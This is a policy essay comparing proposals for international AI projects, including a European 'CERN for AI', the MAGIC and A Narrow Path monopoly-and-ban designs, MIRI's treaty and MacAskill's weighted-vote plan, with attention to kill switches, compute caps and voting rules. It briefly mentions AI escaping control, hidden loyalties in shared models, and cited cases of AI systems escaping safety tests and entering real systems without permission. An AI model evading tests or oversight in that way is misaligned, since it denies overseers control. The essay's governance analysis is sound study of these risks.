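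Abecassis and colleagues reject the cheaper alternatives. They argue that national champions would each duplicate the same expensive infrastructure. They also object that open-weight models come with license terms (Meta's Llama excludes most military uses), and expect security agencies to stop companies from releasing the weights of the most dangerous models, which would widen the gap between open and closed models. The gap may still widen, but in late 2026 open models were only a few months behind, so this free alternative is hard to dismiss.

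**Structure and money.** The partnership would have a few core facilities rather than one per member, because researchers need to work near one another. Training could be spread across data centers in several countries, with some loss of performance. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models might depend on how much they gave. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The paper assumes licensing for illustration and gives no overall budget.

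Member states would appoint the laboratory's leaders, give them freedom to run it, and oversee their work. The Blueprint proposes this arrangement to avoid the slow search for consensus that has held back some earlier international projects. The laboratory would also make a few large bets on new methods, especially ones that make AI more reliable, instead of copying the American companies' spending.

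The paper cites CERN for its system of contributions, and Airbus as evidence that countries can catch up together. Airbus is the closer precedent in one way, because it sells a product. French and German companies founded it in December 1970 to build airliners that neither country could easily afford alone, in a market that American manufacturers dominated. The two countries held equal stakes, which was a safeguard against either one taking control. But Airbus did not deliver more aircraft in a year than Boeing until 2003. Its first airliner flew on American engines, much as a European AI laboratory would run on American chips.

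The Blueprint has no comparable safeguard. It sets no voting rule and no limit on any member's share. It describes companies mainly as suppliers of data, possibly in return for preferential access to the models, and doesn't limit what else they could ask for. The main protection is the mixture of members. A single state can easily keep a powerful model to itself, but members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold one from everybody. The Blueprint also aims to avoid foreign-owned data centers, since the owner could tamper with the work or cut off the power.

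A mixed membership would not protect the smaller members from a few large ones that agreed with each other, or anyone from the laboratory's director. A director with the freedom to move quickly could also more easily start a training run before the members had heard about it. A country that hosted the largest core facility could take over the building, whatever the voting rules.

### Rival designs

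Bengio's essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Journal of Democracy, October 2023) had proposed a more dispersed network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries. They would work under multilateral oversight on safety and on defenses against dangerous AI that others might build. He preferred several laboratories because if there were only one, and its AI escaped control or a faction seized it, nobody else would have an equivalent system to respond with. Under the Blueprint, only a few members would have a core facility, which gives up part of that protection in exchange for scale.

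CFG's *Building CERN for AI* is more specific about who would govern the project. A board of member countries would have ultimate control. Two independent groups of experts would advise it, one on whether the work still served the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The public could see their advice and respond to it. At least a quarter of the computing power and staff budget would go to basic research, to keep quick commercial wins from crowding it out. Program directors would have to defend their plans before outside experts, as directors at Britain's research agency ARIA must, and could then spend freely between checkpoints.

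The expert boards could see a great deal, but they would have no way to stop a project if the member countries ignored them. Their advice would embarrass the members only if it was published in full. CFG also wants a secure track for research with military or criminal uses, so the public would probably learn least about the most worrying work.

| | CFG | Abecassis and colleagues | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
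| Aim | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, eventually at the frontier | Models at or near the frontier | New methods beyond large language models |
| Members | EU and nearby states, with partners such as Britain and Canada | Bridge powers, unnamed | Seven EU states |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | No total | Over €1 billion, €800 million of it private |
| Results | Open and secure tracks | Probably licensed | Open science |

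*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) agrees that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI. It covers both building models in Europe and securing access to foreign ones, but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Independent experts wrote it between May and September 2026. Industry experts commented but had no vote or veto.

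This is cheaper, and it would give European companies the best models immediately. But a guarantee from an American company lasts only as long as the US government allows the company to honor it. Europe would need a way to deter the US from breaking the promise, and the obvious candidate is a threat to withhold ASML's chip-making machines. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that such leverage is less useful in practice than in theory, because using it would do serious diplomatic damage.

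### Would a second developer spread power?

Critics of centralized projects fear putting too much power in one place. Supporters of a CERN for AI reply that power over frontier AI is already concentrated, and that their project would spread it more widely. The Blueprint puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the EU's at 5 percent. If a public laboratory offered a model comparable to an American company's, hospitals and ministries could refuse that company's terms, and Washington would gain less by threatening to cut them off. The laboratory's staff could also help governments assess companies' claims, which RAND Europe notes is hard because European officials often rely on outsiders for technical information.

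A public owner would also have different motives. With no shareholders to please, the laboratory could delay a dangerous product and study problems that make no money. This is a good reason to want one more developer even if public owners are no wiser than private ones, because the two would probably make different mistakes.

The argument only works if the laboratory gets close to the frontier. Customers who depend on the best available model will not switch to one that is a year behind. If the laboratory does get close, it joins a race that many of its supporters think is already too fast. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would instead encourage responsible development elsewhere, because companies would have to compete with it for researchers who care about safety. That seems optimistic, since these researchers have been free to choose more cautious employers for years and the companies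 have not slowed down.

A project that spread power among countries could still concentrate it within them, so it would better protect Europeans from Washington but not necessarily from their own governments. The governments that owned the laboratory would also be its largest customers and its regulators. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, is part of the Commission, one of EFAI's founders. Abecassis and colleagues would also like companies in member countries to build their products on the partnership's shared models, as private firms use public roads. Those companies could then stop spending money on their own models, but a bias or hidden loyalty in a shared model would affect every product built on it.

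### Cost, talent, chips and speed

The Blueprint projects that a leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cluster of chips needed to compete will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. It extends past growth rates from 2025 estimates for Elon Musk's xAI, and warns readers to treat the figures cautiously. The projections for single training runs may be too high. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

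That is encouraging for a newcomer such as EFAI. Its member countries plan to give it 100 million hours of chip time a year, the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running continuously. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, manages perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real training, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million hours. EFAI could do one such run a year, with 30 million hours left for the experiments that come before it. Leading companies often use more compute on experiments than on the final run, so EFAI would have to find a good design with relatively few experiments.

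Total spending is harder to match. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion on data centers and other capital projects that year, more than twice the $300 billion that US companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. Much of this spending serves paying customers, and a research laboratory would not need most of it. CFG's proposal would cost between €10 billion and €12 billion a year, or about €25 for each person in the EU, which governments could afford if they wanted to. EFAI's private partners have promised €160 million a year, which is closer to the budget of a good university institute than to CFG's plan.

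Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from outside the United States and China or work outside them. The figure includes people born in France or India who have lived in California for twenty years, so it shows how many people the project could try to recruit, not how many would come. Pay will be one obstacle. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and two such bonuses would exceed EFAI's private funding for a year. Some researchers would accept less for a public mission and freedom to publish, but they would still need enough chips to do interesting work, which would also take money.

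Newcomers have another disadvantage that barely existed when Marcus first wrote. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. A new public laboratory would have to work more slowly or rent those tools from the companies it was meant to make less necessary.

The claim to independence is weakest on chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a note that sufficient computing power means, in practice, American processors, and their plan assumes that Europe can keep buying them. The plans for the gigafactories rest on the same assumption, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Washington could therefore slow a rival project by delaying export licenses, and an American Manhattan-style project could do the same through priority orders for chips.

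The record on speed is poor so far. The Blueprint projected five gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The Commission didn't open bidding, for up to seven, until July 30, 2026, and Stan reports that about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion had been committed. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes a plan by France, Germany and the Commission to launch a non-profit Frontier AI Initiative in the first quarter of 2026. EFAI appears to be its successor, since it has the same main sponsors and legal character. If so, it is about nine months late.

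Delay matters more here than it did at CERN because the AI frontier keeps moving. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year, and the Blueprint gives 2.4 times for training runs. At either rate, a project with a fixed budget that waits nine months can buy about half as much relative to the frontier, or less. Europe also starts behind. RAND Europe put European models six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones in late 2025. A small project could still find a better method and overtake richer ones, as DeepSeek nearly did in early 2025, but no one can plan when that will happen.

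### What survives of CERN's safeguards

CERN gives each member state one vote, does no military work and publishes its results. These rules are easier to keep when nobody can sell or misuse what the laboratory produces.

If the seven EFAI countries had one vote each and decided ordinary questions by simple majority, as CERN's members do, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with about 60 million people between them, could outvote France, Germany and Italy, with more than 200 million. The three big countries might accept this for a physics laboratory, but they would be less likely to accept it for a model their banks and armies relied on, especially if they had paid for most of it. The countries could still keep equal votes for a few decisions, such as changing whose instructions the AI obeys or dismissing the director. That would protect the small members without letting them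 control the budget.

Private funding also makes CERN's model harder to follow. Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's independence partly to its purely public funding, but companies have promised most of EFAI's first billion. One of them, AMD, sells AI chips and would benefit if the laboratory built its software around them. EFAI's planned legal form offers some protection, because EU rules for such consortia require member states to hold most of the votes, however much others contribute. But even without votes, a company can influence a laboratory that needs its money to keep running.

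The military ban is the least likely to succeed. The Blueprint lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members and argues against foreign models partly on the grounds of defense planning. CFG wants its laboratory to work on cybersecurity, and a general-purpose model would have military uses even if the founding treaty forbade them. The ban could still restrict deliberate military work, such as training a model to choose targets, and it would keep defense ministries from becoming customers that decide what stays secret.

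Publishing model weights is dangerous if they can help an attacker. If EFAI published a better way to train models, American and Chinese companies with far more chips could also use it first. The Blueprint therefore expects EFAI to rely on trade secrets and share findings among members. CERN sends its visiting scientists home after some years to spread what they have learned, but a laboratory that depends on secrets would have to stop them from sharing it.

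Losing open publication is serious because outsiders also rely on it to check CERN. An AI laboratory could keep part of this check by publishing its model specification, its safety test results and a record of how members voted, none of which would help a thief much. Outside inspectors would have to examine the weights and unpublished methods, but neither the Blueprint nor CFG's public description of its boards gives them access that the director could not withdraw.

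### Overseeing without building

Some governments want an international body that would watch frontier developers without being one. On September 22, 2026 the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. Among the signatories were the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, summarizes their requests:

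- Companies should have to test models before release and let qualified outside experts assess them.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider a new body to set standards, verify that developers follow them, and call states together when AI reaches agreed levels of ability.

The signatories cited recent cases of AI systems escaping safety tests and getting into real systems without permission. The body they proposed would not own a laboratory or train models. It could convene meetings and see what developers were doing if they let it in, but it could not stop a training run. The United States and China, which host nearly all frontier development, had not signed and so had not agreed to be inspected. Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either, although Britain's prime minister said that week that he wanted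 to broker a global agreement.

A government can support both ideas. Germany, Finland and the Netherlands signed the statement and also helped to found EFAI, while France joined only the laboratory. A public laboratory could also train inspectors without relying on the companies they would inspect. An inspector who has never trained a frontier model may not know which of a data center's records to ask for. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on similar reasoning but went much further than today's proposals for a CERN for AI, because it would have allowed only the body that employed the inspectors to run dangerous nuclear plants.

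## A single multinational builder and a ban on all others

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would outlaw all other attempts, a step that advocates of a CERN for AI avoid. OpenAI and Google would have to stop training frontier models, and a public laboratory like EFAI could not start.

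### From Hogarth's island to a treaty

The idea had reached a wide audience that April, when Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI startups, published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the Financial Times. Hogarth imagined an "Island", a heavily guarded site with no connection to outside networks, where experts would work on AI that might surpass humanity. Such work would be illegal everywhere else, and a product could leave the island only after its builders had proved it safe. Two months later the British government put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce, which later tested companies' models.

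MAGIC would turn the island into an international organization. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations anywhere else. That limit is a hundredth of the level at which Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report, and *Taking control* (Miotti 2023) put it at around the size of ChatGPT. Companies could train somewhat smaller models if they first gave a regulator evidence that the models were safe, and the smallest would be unrestricted. Software for reading medical images or detecting fraud could continue as before.

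MAGIC itself would go slowly, starting with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best public model in 2023, and looking for designs whose abilities its researchers could understand and limit. It would build something more capable only after proving the existing models safe, and if it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they have little evidence for safer designs, so MAGIC might spend years without improving on GPT-4's abilities.

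They leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this and what laws a ban would need. They expect the United States and a few other countries to impose moratoria at home first, and a treaty to grow out of those. *Taking control*, which Miotti wrote for the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, proposes that governments see a draft treaty within six months of the summit and that most of the major AI powers sign within twelve. The governments at the summit signed a declaration about the risks but set no cap.

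### How its advocates would run it

Any country could join, and Hausenloy and colleagues hope the United States and China will lead the way. They want as many countries as possible to take part in the moratorium but would limit the research to a few carefully chosen people, so a government could be a full member without learning much about the laboratory's work. The laboratory would be in a neutral, stable country such as Singapore. They would also accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be less secure.

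Recruiters would weigh candidates' expertise, conflicts of interest, security records and nationality. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and sign secrecy agreements that they could be imprisoned for breaking. Their contracts would stop them from doing similar work after they left, though this would matter only if the ban on other projects failed. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep a secret, but it was much better at keeping secrets from Congress than from the Soviet Union. Miotti wants governments to protect whistleblowers who report dangers at AI companies. Neither paper proposes the same protection for MAGIC's own staff.

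Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and already track large jobs, would do most of the policing outside the project. Governments would order them to refuse any training run above the cap, and would check on one another's compliance. Members would also build a directory of advanced chips, and would deny chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Miotti adds an emergency system with officials who watch for danger, a fast way to raise the alarm, and a "kill switch" to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Governments would test the system every few months, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

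In Miotti's version, MAGIC would also set the cap, lower it as algorithms improved, and certify the national regulators who supervise smaller models, so it would both develop AI and write the rules for all other developers.

Members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first ones to be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MAGIC would vet these results for safety and give them to every member, since another copy costs almost nothing. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, members would divide the economic gains "equitably", but the proposal has no formula for this, no budget, and no scale for members' contributions.

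The largest gap in the two 2023 papers is in decision-making, since neither contains a voting rule or a procedure for appointing or dismissing a director. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for the Canadian think tank CIGI, goes further. It would create a council for the main political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory, and a way to settle disputes. Only the laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI of extreme risk until adequate safeguards existed. The laboratory and the agency would be separate, so the builder would not inspect itself.

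### *A Narrow Path* and what came after

ControlAI, the nonprofit that Miotti founded, developed the idea in *A Narrow Path* (2024), a three-phase plan. Governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions strong enough to keep the ban in place despite rivalry between states. They would wait until then to develop what the plan calls transformative AI, which could automate large amounts of work but would remain under human control.

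The builder reappears in the second phase as GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. A separate commission, which Miotti compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor chips and check that countries enforced the rules. This corrects the main flaw in his earlier design. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview, he explains two other additions:

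- **A limit on each data center.** Inspectors could then calculate how long a cheat would need. If a data center could perform only 10^24 operations a month, a secret run of 10^26 would take more than eight years there, unless its owners smuggled in more chips.
- **A test against remote workers.** If an AI did the same tasks better than people who work online, regulators would treat it as though it had crossed the compute limit, however little compute its developers had used. Today's best models would probably fail this test on a good deal of software work.

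The interviewer asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on the promised benefits, given that a discovery in biology might also help someone make a weapon. Miotti replied that some results might go only to the governments of member countries. That is a sensible precaution, but members would have to trust GUARD to decide what they could safely receive.

ControlAI's campaign has since moved away from proposing a multinational builder. Its *Direct Institutional Plan* asks citizens to persuade their own lawmakers to ban superintelligence and license advanced AI, as a step toward a treaty. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offenses and oblige the British government to seek a global ban. Bills of this kind rarely become law without the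 government's support.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international prohibition. Treaty members would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The essay does not mention a consortium or GUARD. Elsewhere Miotti has written that a global ban has to come before any plan to build superintelligence safely, and that it is "unclear to us" whether anyone should ever attempt to build it. ControlAI no longer campaigns for a joint laboratory, though it has not renounced the idea.

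### Does the danger require a monopoly?

Advocates of MAGIC argue that competition pushes developers to build AI faster than they can make it safe. As long as several developers are allowed to build it, each has to keep up with the others, so the race ends only when all but one have to stop. And since no country would accept a rival's monopoly over something so powerful, they argue, the remaining builder has to belong to all countries.

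Some evidence supports the claim about competition. Miotti's interviewer observed that new companies keep forming on the promise of being more careful than the old ones, and each adds another competitor to the race. But the danger of the race depends on how hard advanced AI is to control, and informed people disagree about that. Miotti quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. If the greater danger comes from the people who control AI, a monopoly could make it worse.

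The claim that only exclusivity can end the race is the weakest part of the proposal. In Miotti's design, the cap stops the companies, and it would stop them just as well if MAGIC built nothing. Governments could also slow everyone down without choosing a winner. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Miotti would answer that many developers working just below a limit are harder to watch than one, and that countries will soon stop respecting the limit if they see others edging past it. This is a good reason to have few developers, but it does not show that there must be only one. Exclusivity would also fail to end the race if a country with its own chips refused to join.

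A multinational builder makes it easier to persuade countries to sign the ban. Governments that gave up building frontier AI themselves could expect something in return, and countries without an AI industry would gain a say in its development that they lack today.

Shared control is probably the best way to make a monopoly acceptable, though not the only one. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries have accepted that five states may keep nuclear weapons, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament. The countries that gave up nuclear weapons got no vote over those the five kept. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left. Forethought also wants the AI project's monopoly to come with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. That is a reason to share control even if nobody objects to the monopoly.

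A consortium of many governments would not necessarily be democratic. Miotti says that MAGIC would put advanced AI under "democratic oversight", but he counts China among the powers that would have to agree. The polls he cites found that 78 percent of British respondents wanted a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, and that 82 percent of Americans did not trust technology executives to regulate it. These results show support for a regulator, but the pollsters did not ask about a single worldwide developer.

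### Enforcing the ban

A cap on compute has to fall as algorithms improve, or someone will build a forbidden model without exceeding it. On Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or a month on 1,000 chips. EFAI's planned yearly allowance would cover more than 140 such runs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years fewer than 40 chips could match one of these runs in a month. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that perhaps 30 organizations in the world could assemble enough compute for a state-of-the-art model, but nobody could list everyone who owns 40 chips.

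They acknowledge the problem and would lower the cap over time. Readers of *A Narrow Path* made the same objection to its reliance on watching large data centers. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes a more thorough system. States would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track each new chip from the factory, install hardware that detects forbidden training, and restrict research that would make the cap less effective. People could keep using existing models. The restriction on research is a serious drawback, because it would forbid scientists to look for, or perhaps to publish, certain kinds of mathematics and computer code.

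This strengthens the complaint that a ban would need authoritarian control over technology. Miotti replies that people are also forbidden to build nuclear bombs in their backyards, and few call that tyranny. He adds that if dangerous AI spreads first, governments will need far more intrusive surveillance later. The comparison with nuclear bombs holds while frontier training needs a building that satellites can see, but it is much weaker if officials have to look for 40 chips in an office.

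The 2023 papers rely on export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, which work best against weak countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet Chinese models are only months behind. If the United States refused to join, the others could withhold Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips, but Taiwan depends on American protection. Miotti says that coercing a nuclear power would be "quite tricky" and that the alternative to cooperation is war, so he would try cooperation first.

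He also points to the IAEA as proof that such systems work. Its inspectors caught North Korea breaking the rules in the early 1990s, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA cannot make the United States or Russia give up their warheads either. The Baruch Plan had the same gap, and no version of MAGIC specifies who would act if Washington or Beijing began a forbidden training run, or whether the other members would be willing to fight over it.

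### Who could stop the consortium?

If the ban worked, MAGIC would have the only advanced AI in the world, so checks on it would matter more than checks on any company, but the 2023 papers describe very few.

| | What the papers provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see what MAGIC does? | Vetted staff, in separate compartments | Whether outside inspectors may examine its models |
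| Who can say no? | World leaders, with advice from experts | Which leaders, and how many must agree |
| Can they enforce it? | A kill switch for developers and cloud companies | Who could shut down MAGIC's own site if its director or host refused |
| Are they independent of its head? | Nothing | Who appoints and removes the director |

A reader of *A Narrow Path* noted that a compute provider or developer responsible for shutting down a model may be slow to act because of the cost, and suggested giving regulators the kill switch. By the same reasoning, somebody outside MAGIC would hold the switch for MAGIC's models.

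*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* starts from there. It would concentrate most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites under one international organization, and let the member states monitor that organization and stop it themselves. Their options would range from jointly operated switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. This is a much better answer to the third question in the table. But a state able to halt the project alone could also threaten to do so whenever it wanted a larger share, and small members could probably intervene only through the shared switches.

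Critics also worry that a single laboratory would be a single target for thieves and would have no independent team to notice mistakes in its safety methods. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Their network of laboratories would restore some of that variety, and they suggest that MAGIC might lend computing power to outside researchers. But those researchers would depend on MAGIC for the means to criticize it, and none could train a rival model to check its results. An advocate could reply that today's companies compete on speed more than they check one another's safety work, and that a laboratory with no customers to lose could publish its failures. That assumes the laboratory wants to publish them, and MAGIC would have secrecy rules backed by prison sentences.

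Deadlock among the members would do less harm in some decisions than in others. Suppose eight of ten members had to approve any larger training run. Any three could block it, causing a delay that the advocates think is safe. But the members would also have to keep lowering the cap. If that took eight votes too, three governments with promising AI companies could block reductions while algorithms improved, until dangerous systems could be trained without breaking the ban. A sensible treaty would lower the cap automatically and require a large majority to raise it or pause the reductions.

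### A ban with no builder

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, proposes a treaty without a consortium. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories would neither develop superintelligence nor let anyone under their jurisdiction work toward it. They would not have to enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, but they would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to enforce it. The treaty lists sanctions and asset restrictions and, as a last resort, recognizes a right to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI is more candid here than Miotti was in 2023, since any ban meant to bind everyone may lead to such operations, which would be a desperate step against a country with nuclear weapons.

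Legislators have proposed a ban without a multinational builder. On September 3, 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call such systems AGI, and some companies' current models might already qualify. The bill can bind only people within reach of American law, although Sanders's Senate office says he wants a ban "at home and around the world". Opponents argue in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* that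 a ban would drive the research underground or into less trustworthy countries.

Having no builder would avoid several of MAGIC's problems, because there would be no director to restrain, no forbidden models to steal, and nothing to divide among the members. Governments would still need inspectors, a cap that falls over time, and a way to respond to a great power that cheats, but inspectors who build nothing would have much less power to abuse. They might also be less skilled without a frontier laboratory to train them.

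Countries would also have less reason to sign. They would gain only protection from a danger that many governments do not believe in, and patients would have to wait longer for any cure that advanced AI might find. Some critics add that MIRI's treaty has no exit plan. A commenter on *New report*, the LessWrong post that announced the treaty, replied that it would create a governing body that could change the rules as knowledge improved. If that body ever decided that someone could safely build superintelligence, its members would have to choose the builder while companies in several countries were eager to begin.

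## A US-led coalition with weighted votes

The 2023 papers on MAGIC contain no voting rule, and MIRI's treaty would leave any choice of builder to a later body. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, specifies both in a January 2026 plan that he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Nine allied democracies would found a single project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the project and run it from day to day, but its partners could block US decisions on a short list of important matters.

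MacAskill offers the plan as a best guess that is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and Forethought does not currently plan to take this research further. He went into detail anyway because a sudden event could make governments want to set up an international project quickly.

### Members, money and the ban

Five of the founders (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, supply things essential to chip factories. Taiwan would not be a founder, even though the chipmaker TSMC is based there, because MacAskill wants China to be able to join. Taiwan could buy shares later as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount in return for its factories.

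The eight founders other than the United States would together hold 15 percent of the shares, and all nine founders would invest in proportion to their shares. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. Half of this would be split equally among them and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals to pay for successive training runs.

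The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Eventually it would build superintelligence. This would probably bring AGI sooner, even though the plan is meant to reduce danger. MacAskill accepts this because a project with a long lead could pause and resume development. He also expects automated researchers to do far more safety work than people can, so he would rather have extra months after they exist than before.

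Members would promise not to train models with more than 10^27 operations outside the project, unless the project approved the run and could verify that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. Forethought singles out that ability because it could set off an intelligence explosion, and would rather encourage helpful abilities such as forecasting. But the limit is already too high to ban frontier training. By Jared Kaplan's account, Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than a tenth of that compute. Members could lower the limit, and would have to do so at once to get the monopoly that the plan depends on.

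### Counting the votes

Countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on a board of governors. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

How much the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on who buys the 23 percent of shares, because companies could own shares but not vote. This assumes that shares without votes are not counted in the total, and that the 10 percent for countries in good standing carries votes.

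| Who holds the 23 percent | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries hold all of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Countries and companies hold half each | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies hold all of it | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Nobody has bought any yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |

In the long run, the United States seems unlikely to hold two-thirds of the votes, because companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points. The start is more awkward, because the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, until the project sold its first shares. During that period, the members would choose a company and decide what the AI should obey.

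MacAskill's draft treaty allocates votes "in proportion to equity" and gives companies none, but it doesn't specify whether company shares count in the total. If they did, the United States would keep 52 of 100 votes however many shares companies bought. Once companies had bought all the shares available to them, other members could cast only 25 votes, and the United States would need 14.7 of those to reach two-thirds. If company shares didn't count, the United States would then hold 52 of 77 votes, which is more than two-thirds, and would need nobody's support. The treaty needs another sentence to settle which rule applies.

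It is also unclear whether the countries in good standing would have votes. The draft gives them part of the profits but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If they had no votes, the United States would start with 52 of 67 votes, or 78 percent, and would keep two-thirds if companies eventually bought 12 points or more.

In all these cases, a major decision would still need the support of six founders, so the United States would have to win over five of its eight partners. Any four partners could block it, including the other four members of the Five Eyes or the four chip suppliers. This rule is in MacAskill's summary of the plan, but the draft treaty omits it, probably by mistake, and requires only two-thirds of the votes. If the founders signed the draft as written, the United States might be able to make even major decisions alone from the first day.

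The 1964 Intelsat agreements avoided the problem by requiring that important decisions receive a fixed share of votes from members other than the United States, no matter how many votes the United States held. The same rule would solve the problem in MacAskill's plan, and no one would have to settle the status of company shares.

About a fifth of the international bodies set up in the decades after the Second World War weight their members' votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey of the literature. Development banks are typical examples. Powerful states join such bodies more readily, but weaker members run a greater risk of exploitation and tend to comply less. Security organizations are more likely to require unanimity, as NATO does. An AGI project would be both an investment and a security organization,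 so it is hard to know which precedent to follow. ITER, the fusion reactor project whose members include the United States, China and Russia, gives the European Union 45 percent of the votes but requires unanimity on its budget, its new members and its director-general. MacAskill's plan gives its largest member a larger share of the votes than that and requires it to get other members' consent less often.

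### Which decisions are major

Forethought's idea is that a project could get most of the benefits of international control by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions. The list of major decisions is therefore the main check in the plan. In the draft treaty, it covers:

- the choice of company, and any transfer of commercial rights to one,
- limits on the model specification, such as a rule against loyalty to one country or person,
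- the deployment of models and the release of their weights,
- whether to exclude a country that wants to join, and whether a non-member is in good standing,
- amendments to the treaty and its enforcement.

The list leaves out the budget, the appointment of the project's head, the size and timing of training runs, and permission for members to train above the limit. A responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safety measures to more capable models, would need two-thirds of the votes, and a good policy could govern training runs. If the policy did not, the United States could allow a large run by an American company and refuse a similar one in Japan.

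The word "deploy" may also be too narrow, because developers usually use it to mean releasing a model to users. In an intelligence explosion, the first dangerous use would probably happen inside the project, when an AI began to design its successor, and the members might never vote on that.

Requiring a two-thirds vote for enforcement hurts the partners. If the United States broke the treaty, the others could not reach two-thirds without its votes, because it holds 52 percent. When the European Union considers suspending a member's rights, it leaves that member's vote out of the count. The same rule here would let the partners act, at least formally.

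A footnote in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), by MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, shows why the boundary between ordinary and major decisions matters so much. They suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. The risk is then 20 percent if one leader controls the project, but 0.16 percent (0.2 to the power of four) if four leaders would all have to conspire.

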